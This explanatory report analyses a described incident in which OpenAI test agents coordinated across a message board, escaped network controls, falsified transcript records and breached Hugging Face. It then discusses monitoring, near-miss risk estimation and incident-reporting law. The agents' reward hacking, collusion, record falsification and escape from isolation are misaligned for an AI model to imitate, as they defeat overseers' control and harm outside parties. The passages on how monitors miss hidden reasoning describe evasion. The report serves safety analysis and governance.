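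The failure to pass on information is harder to excuse in this way. One team saw the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. Staff could see that agents meant to be isolated from each other were exchanging messages, and that this was worth reporting upwards, without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. An analyst using STAMP would look for this kind of missing feedback.

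The repair of 5 and 6 July also shows how a company can close one route to an accident without removing the hazard. Staff fixed a flaw in one piece of software but did not address the agents' tendency to look for a way out, and thousands of agents could still reach the same shared service. Once the tests resumed, the agents could get out by finding another flaw.

Neither report explains why the news from May was not passed on, or who approved the restart and on what grounds. OpenAI says its report focuses on technical lessons and that it is reviewing its response to such incidents separately. The outside team had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned remedies. The public record of this incident mostly goes no higher than the on-call staff, whereas RAIB's investigators at Grayrigg traced the causes up to the railway company's policies on track access.

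### What the agents were after

The best-established findings are about scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The number of messages is the most reliable figure, because the investigators had a copy of the board. To check that they also had the right transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and found the agent responsible for 99. The figure of 700 is slightly less certain because it depends on an AI model's interpretation of what each agent was doing.

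The agents' reasons are much less certain, and the two reports describe them differently. OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the test was scored. Agents had already worked out the answers by a shortcut, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to get around a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

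The evidence for this came from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI model read their transcripts and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The team had no time to check these classifications carefully. The two accounts therefore overlap a good deal. But when planning the next test, a developer who accepts OpenAI's account will make the answers harder to find, while one who accepts the other account will also ask what the agents believe about the scoring.

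What an agent writes before it acts is useful evidence of why it acted, but not proof. The usual check is to rerun the model with one change, such as adding a clear statement of how the test is scored. The outside team could not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident.

The team's three members could not have read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it did not point out that an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in deliberately innocent terms. The investigators found no instance of the model lying to them, but doubt that they would have noticed.

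Some of the transcripts were unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified the record of what a command did. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments. But OpenAI's report says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. OpenAI may be referring to other attempts or other logs. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to verify it, so the discrepancy is unresolved.

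According to both reports, impossible tasks played a large part. No model has solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join. These comparisons are more useful for a risk model than an account of the attack, because they include agents that did not take part. The outside team analysed only agents that had used the board, so it could not determine how they differed from the tens of thousands of others.

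Only OpenAI looked at how the behaviour arose in training. It reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings more and more as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised sharing rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it, and training reinforced the copying. Such reinforcement is a plausible cause of the behaviour and probably the most important finding for prevention, but no one outside OpenAI has examined the records behind it.

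### What had OpenAI assessed beforehand?

OpenAI has not published a risk model for the environment in which the test took place, though it may have had one. The closest public equivalent is a passage in the technical report on the purpose of the network controls. They were meant to prevent uncontrolled outside connections and visits to forbidden destinations, and to let staff see what a model was doing on the network. OpenAI says the controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

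OpenAI had thought of the basic hazard, that agents might reach the internet. According to the report, three things combined to defeat the controls: unexpected coordination between agents, previously unknown flaws in supporting software, and indirect routes through the network. Coordination between agents was a fairly new danger, and an analyst could have missed it. The risk from unknown flaws was easier to foresee, because the test measured how well agents could find and exploit software flaws, and the barriers around the test were also software. An analyst who took the purpose of the test seriously would have considered whether agents that did well could also break through those barriers.

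OpenAI also calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The combination may have been unexpected, but each factor was already known to someone. The test's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets could not be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the messages had started in May. A team that drew a fault tree at the end of June could have included all three factors if the people who knew about each had shared what they knew. It is also hard to call the confluence rare, because agents had found ways onto the internet several times in the preceding six weeks.

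OpenAI's published frameworks barely addressed this setting. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) came out on 28 May, two days after the agents first accessed the internet without authorisation. It covers loss of control, but its main response to a dangerous finding is to withhold the model from release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack.

The Preparedness Framework comes closer. But in the version set out in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and it placed no model at that level until September. OpenAI may well have had stricter internal rules for its tests, but an outsider reading the published documents in June would have learned much more about when a model was safe to release than about when it was safe to test.

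That gap is a problem for capability thresholds in general. A developer has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and a good test removes safeguards and draws out the model's full capabilities. Testing this way makes the result trustworthy but also makes an accident more likely, before anyone knows which safeguards the model needs.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

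OpenAI makes two kinds of claim about what would have stopped the attack, the first of which concerns the safeguards on its products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers use. This is good news for customers, but it is weaker evidence about the next hacking test, because OpenAI leaves such safeguards out of those tests to see what a model can do without them.

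The second claim, which OpenAI made in August, is that the monitoring system it had installed by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In this system, AI models read the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI gave more detail in October. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

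How long before the breach an alert would have come depends on what counts as an escape. In OpenAI's table of events, agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours later. An alert half an hour after the agents reached the internet would have come three days before the breach, so OpenAI was probably counting from a later step. Even 30 hours would have been ample time to stop a test.

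A replay shows that the monitor detects this incident, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would detect the next one, because OpenAI developed the monitor after studying what these agents did. The company says it has become better at recognising the kinds of behaviour in the incident "with the benefit of hindsight". Even if the replay had been a fair trial, one success in one attempt is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. The replay also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise in a normal week, and staff who receive too many will start to ignore them.

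These agents also made their intentions easy to see by writing openly about cheating. The outside team found no evidence that they had disguised their reasoning to fool the scorer. A model that left its intentions out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch. OpenAI acknowledged this in November and says it now measures how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

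In the summer, the response to an alert failed as well as detection. On 27 June an alert went off and responders traced it to the message board, but the test went on. An alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if someone had acted on it, so OpenAI's new rule for responders may matter more than the monitor. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. As far as the report shows, the staff on call on 27 June had no such rule.

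An incident in September provides better evidence about the monitoring system than the replay does, because nobody knew about the incident in advance. During training, a model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. But the model escaped from an environment that OpenAI had spent two months strengthening, and the incident resembled the July one closely enough that a monitor built with July in mind might be expected to catch it.

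### What changed by November

OpenAI's first changes were specific to the incident. It blocked the hacking test, disconnected the service that the agents had misused, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model. The August report then set out broader plans for stronger isolation, wider monitoring, changes to training, and clearer rules about who can stop a test. By October the company was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and tests, as well as its employees' use of its coding agent.

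The September escape led to a much larger interruption. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Control Room is part of the equipment that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't made its own off switch.

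OpenAI said in its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that the July incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. It had cut its training systems off from the live internet and was monitoring every internal use in which a model has tools. It also said it has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the training environment. One of their goals is to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from, so OpenAI now tests for coordination between agents, which it had not expected in July.

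Most of these measures would also help against incidents unlike the one in July. A faster off switch works whatever the reason for using it, and a network with no internet connection blocks many routes that nobody has found yet. Other measures are more specific to the July incident, including some of the training data and alerts that OpenAI designed around the behaviour it had observed. The company's November statement describes the measures it has put in place, but outsiders have so far published little about how well they work.

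The investigation was not the only reason for these changes. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI described them as part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable, and that Astra's abilities were a reason for some of the pauses. OpenAI might have adopted several of these measures without the break-in, though probably not as quickly.

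### Anthropic looks at its own tests

The Free Press Journal reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. The timing suggests that OpenAI's accident prompted Anthropic to search its records.

If so, the search was more useful to a risk analyst than another month spent on the details of Hugging Face. Investigating one break-in can't show whether it was a freak event, but cases at a second company, with different models, make that much less likely. They also suggest that the hazard lies partly in how the industry tests for hacking ability, not only in OpenAI's network. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, most of them presumably far less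 serious.

An analyst can't calculate a breach rate from Anthropic's cases without also knowing how many tests the company ran without a breach. A company that searches its records for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face will also find mostly that kind of incident, and may miss others.

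## How can incidents and near misses correct a risk model?

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Analysts can use one to correct a risk model without waiting for anyone to get hurt, if someone records it and works out where it fits among the model's scenarios.

### From one event to a better model

Suppose 100 customers use the coding agent for a year. The fault tree put each customer's annual chance of a mistaken deletion at 2%, so the company expects about two deletions. Its staff record six, but backups restore all the data each time.

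Besides the deletions, the staff need to record what each customer had asked for, which version of the AI model was running, what permissions it had and what limited the damage. They also need to know how many customers were using the agent, since six deletions among 10,000 customers would be good news.

Next, the analyst looks for the event among the existing scenarios. The event tree already has a path for a deletion followed by a successful restore, so the analyst only has to revise a probability. From the new records alone, the analyst would estimate a 6% annual chance of deletion. The six successful restores are weak evidence that the backups are reliable, because if one customer in ten had no usable backup, six restores in a row would still succeed 53% of the time. The estimated chance of permanent loss therefore rises from 0.2% to as much as 0.6%, although nobody has lost any data.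 A careful analyst would probably choose a figure between these, depending on how much evidence supported the original 2% chance of deletion.

Some events have no branch in the tree. For example, a customer might notice, before any disk has failed, that the agent has shortened the backup period. The analyst then has to add a branch, estimate its probability, and look for similar dangers, such as an agent that turns off an alert because it was told to reduce the number of messages.

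Finally, the company rechecks the decisions it based on the old risk model. If its safety case claimed that deletions were rare, the company needs a new figure or a narrower claim. If the agent bypassed a permission check that had stopped it in testing, the test results are no longer good evidence that the agent is below a capability threshold, and the company has to test it again.

This last step is easy to skip. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but did not act on them. For example, the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, caused several deaths and injuries in the 1980s. Operators and regulators discounted incidents with the machine because they were so confident in it.

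Repeated near misses can make people less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had come to treat warning signs as normal before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. The mistake is partly statistical. If a type of near miss has a one-in-ten chance of becoming an accident, ten in a row will still pass without an accident about 35% of the time.

### How the American nuclear regulator scores a near miss

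The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used its Accident Sequence Precursor programme for this kind of learning. In 1978 the Lewis group, which had criticised the Reactor Safety Study, recommended using the study's methods to analyse precursors, events that complete part of a path to a serious accident. After Three Mile Island, an official inquiry called for the whole industry to evaluate its operating experience systematically. The NRC set up the programme in response.

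*Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (NRC, 2024) explains how the NRC analyses events at nuclear plants. Plant operators report events, and the Idaho National Laboratory screens out about 85% of them. For events that need detailed study, an analyst changes the NRC's risk model of the plant to match what happened. The model then gives a conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the other generator has a 2% chance of also failing, and the crew would then have a 5% chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

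When equipment breaks but isn't needed before it is fixed, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The fault may have started well before it was found, since a generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since the previous test. If a second generator was out for maintenance on five of those days, the analyst has to include the overlap. The operator gets 30 days to comment on any event that the analyst classes as a precursor.

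In most cases, an event counts as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls a precursor "important" from one in 10,000 and "significant" from one in 1,000. The highest figure in the Commission's list of significant precursors is 0.4, for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started the fire, which destroyed cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The most recent event in the list is from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a damaged reactor vessel and other faults, with a combined probability of 0.006.

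Davis-Besse also had an earlier precursor that deserved more attention than its score suggests. In September 1977, a pressure-relief valve there stuck open, 18 months before one did at Three Mile Island. The programme gives the 1977 event a probability of only one in 1,000. That figure may be right, but the event is a reason to study lower-scoring events too.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators filed 165 reports in 2024, and nine of the reported events were precursors. The NRC found a tenth, which the plant had not reported, through an inspection. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the combined risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of the danger. Although the overall number was low, the NRC also found 16 precursors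 involving emergency diesel generators in three years, which equalled the record. A plant operator could use that finding without trusting the exact probabilities.

The scores can only be as accurate as the plant models used to calculate them. Most of these models leave out fires inside the plant, although a fire caused the most serious precursor on the list, so analysts have to judge fire risk separately and more roughly. Analysts also correct the models as they work, for example by adding a shared cause of failure or another way for the crew to recover. They never see some faults, because operators do not usually have to report the failure of one safety system if a duplicate was available.

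### The same calculation for AI

An AI developer could use the same method. Suppose a developer has accumulated 50 model-years, where one model-year is one AI model in use for one year. There has been no serious accident, but staff have recorded three near misses. In the worst, an agent obtained an administrator's password for a water company's control system, and its session expired before it used the password. Experts put the chance that this would have become a serious accident at 0.1. They give the other two near misses 0.02 and 0.005. The estimated accident rate is

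(0.1 + 0.02 + 0.005) / 50 = 0.0025 per model-year

or one serious accident in 400 model-years. Without the near misses, the developer would know only that 50 model-years had passed without an accident, and the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 6% a year. The new estimate of 0.25% is far more specific, but the extra information comes from the three conditional probabilities, which the experts had to take from a risk model. If they should have given the first near miss 0.3, the rate would be 0.0065.

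With so few events, chance also affects the count. A developer that sees three near misses in a period could have a long-run average anywhere between about 0.6 and 8.8 per period.

New AI models make the estimate even less reliable, because most of the 50 model-years may come from models the developer has since retired. A near miss given a weight of 0.1 with an older model might need 0.5 with a more capable one. The Commission's analysts can at least start from a risk model of the plant where the event happened.

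Usage also changes. A model with 1,000 customers and one with ten million each add one model-year in a year, though the second has far more opportunities to cause an accident. Counting tasks instead of model-years would help, unless customers start giving the agent more dangerous tasks.

If staff notice only one near miss in five, the rate rises to 0.0125, assuming that the unnoticed ones are no worse than those noticed. They may well be worse, because a model that hides its actions is harder to catch and more dangerous. Better monitoring can also make a system look less safe by finding more near misses in the same number of tasks. A developer that compares this year's near misses with last year's therefore needs to know whether its monitoring changed.

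### What investigators can learn from AI incidents

To use a near miss, an analyst needs to know its causes as well as its outcome. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al.) divides the causes into three groups. System factors are choices in design and development, such as not filtering what the agent reads. Contextual factors are features of the setting, such as the agent's tools or a web page with a planted instruction. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures of understanding or decision, such as mistaking the planted instruction for a user's request. The cognitive error comes immediately before the incident, but it arises from system and contextual factors.

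The division helps because an analyst who knows only that the agent misread an instruction can revise just one number in the fault tree. If the investigators also find that the instruction came from a public website and that the agent had no filter, the analyst can work out which other customers face the same danger. The developer can add a filter, and customers can block the site. The groups overlap somewhat. For instance, an agent's reward function is part of the system, but the task determines the goal it encodes. The framework also doesn't estimate how often any of these causes occurs.

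*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews how companies, regulators and researchers define, monitor, report and analyse AI incidents. It found no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses, although older high-risk industries collect them routinely. Automatic monitoring is a poor substitute, since people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services that the review cites. Evidence of some problems is also split between the model's developer, a cloud provider and the company that built the product, so none of them sees all of it.

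Sidhu and colleagues also found no agreement on what an incident report is for. A report might contain enough detail to establish the cause, or only alert someone that an investigation is needed. The European Commission's draft template includes an end date without defining it, so a company could give the date it fixed the system or the date the harm stopped. This ambiguity would matter to anyone trying to copy the nuclear programme, because the risk from a fault depends on how long it lasted.

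### Why counts are not rates

Public databases record many AI incidents, but their totals alone don't measure danger. Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks or users. If a database receives 100 reports one year and 200 the next, while people use AI ten times as much, the number of reports per use has fallen by 80%. Reports could also double without any change in use if journalists became more interested in AI incidents.

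The definition of an incident affects the count too. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms, while the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no settled rule on whether to count one incident or many when one faulty model affects 1,000 people. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors to encourage people to send in reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) say that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases lack support from industry and government.

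Pittaras and McGregor (2022) note in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident. They therefore mark each entry in their classification as "known" or only "potential".

Databases are much more useful for finding missing scenarios, because one well-documented case is enough to add a branch to a fault tree. Wei and Heim mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. An analyst could learn from that case that the danger is real without knowing how many other companies use the system.

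### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report events that they would otherwise keep to themselves, but neither law covers near misses in general. The definitions and deadlines in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights, or harm from a catastrophic risk |
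| Events without harm | Not covered | A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required |

The European deadlines come from Article 73 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission has published one report template for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose developers can follow the Code of Practice.

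New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the act would have counted only disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The final version is wider but has the same limits as California's.

California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody had died or been injured. Some agents had falsified their transcripts, so one could argue that the law's deception clause applied, but that clause also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to bring out the deception. The state's law therefore did not require a report on one of the most informative failures of frontier AI so far,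 although OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

SB 53's definition doesn't exclude events that happen during training or a company's own use of a model, but most will fall below the threshold because they are less likely to injure anyone. GovAI wants the US state and EU rules to include such events explicitly.

Two bills in the US Congress would go further. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous activity within seven days, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). For the most serious incidents, the Department of Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

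The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, combines incident reporting with risk-management plans and reviews by independent organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that one of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Its federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Whether this would improve reporting depends on how Congress defines an incident, since a narrow federal definition could replace broader state ones.

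The November elections made the prospects harder to judge. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January have to start again. California may move sooner. On 18 November it published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

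### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Together, these changes would probably have brought the July break-in under the reporting rules, and possibly the September escape too.

The third is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The outside investigators of the July break-in had to rely on OpenAI to set their scope and provide their records. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

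Fourth, GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it. Fifth, it wants rules on which data developers must preserve. Both get less public attention than near-miss reporting, but an analyst can't do much with a report if nobody knows whose agent was involved or the logs no longer exist.

The sixth recommendation is to try "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The seventh would require developers to plan repairs, have someone check that they carried them out, and make sure the rest of the industry hears the lessons. Judging by Kroll and colleagues' examples, this may be the most important of the seven, because warnings are only useful if someone acts on them.

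### The costs of wider reporting

Near misses are more common than accidents, so wider reporting would create more work for companies and regulators. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge this burden, but cite the argument that harms too small to notice individually may be serious in total. Staff in the nuclear programme studied only 24 of the 165 reports from 2024 after the first screening, which suggests that screening is a workable compromise. AI regulators would need their own screening rules, and might receive far more reports from a product with millions of users.

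Companies also worry that a candid report will be used against them in court. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours for this reason, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Wei and Heim explain that a system designed for learning often needs different rules from one designed to hold companies responsible. In American aviation, NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for the regulator. NASA does not regulate airlines and can promise to keep reporters anonymous. A similar system for AI could collect reports of near misses that companies would hide from a regulator. But legal protection should not cover the harm itself, or a negligent company could escape responsibility by reporting it.

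Useful incident reports may contain customers' conversations, files and business secrets. Removing names only partly protects this information, because researchers have shown that people can sometimes recover sensitive information from data even after names are removed. Investigators could see the full records under confidentiality rules and publish only the causes and remedies, but outsiders would then be less able to check the findings.

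Sharing incident reports is harder when security is involved, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a network might help criminals do the same. Wei and Heim therefore distinguish safety hazards, where sharing is critical to learning, from security vulnerabilities, where sharing carries its own risks. AI incidents often involve both. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how they use it in practice.

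These legal, privacy and security problems are good reasons to control who sees a report and how much detail it contains. They are weaker reasons to exclude near misses altogether, because a company that waits for an accident before reporting will face the same problems as well as the harm.

### When the first accident can't be undone

Learning from near misses works only if they come before the accident, and they may not. If an event like the Browns Ferry fire has a 40% chance of causing core damage, there is a 40% chance that the first such event will be the accident. Even if the chance were one in ten, some industries would have the accident without any warning.

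Reports may also arrive too late to help stop the incident they describe. The break-in at Hugging Face was over within days, while California allows 15 days for most reports. Someone therefore has to detect and stop an incident without waiting for a report, though the report can still help prevent later ones.

Nuclear engineers could learn from Three Mile Island because little radiation escaped and the industry survived. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system copying itself to computers that nobody could switch off, might offer no comparable opportunity, because even a prompt revision of controls may come too late to undo the harm. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that waiting for severe failures before updating controls is unsafe, and that organisations should use near misses to revise their tests and policies.

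At the invented rate of 0.0025 accidents per model-year, 100 models in use would have a 22% chance of at least one accident within a year. A developer could wait for more near misses to make the estimate more precise, but the public would be exposed to the danger in the meantime. If the accident could not be undone, the developer would need strong safeguards before the first use, including isolation, limits on access and a reliable way to stop the system. The developer could then use near-miss reports to find where those safeguards were failing. If an agent got past two of three barriers, the developer should stop and repair those two, even though the third had held.
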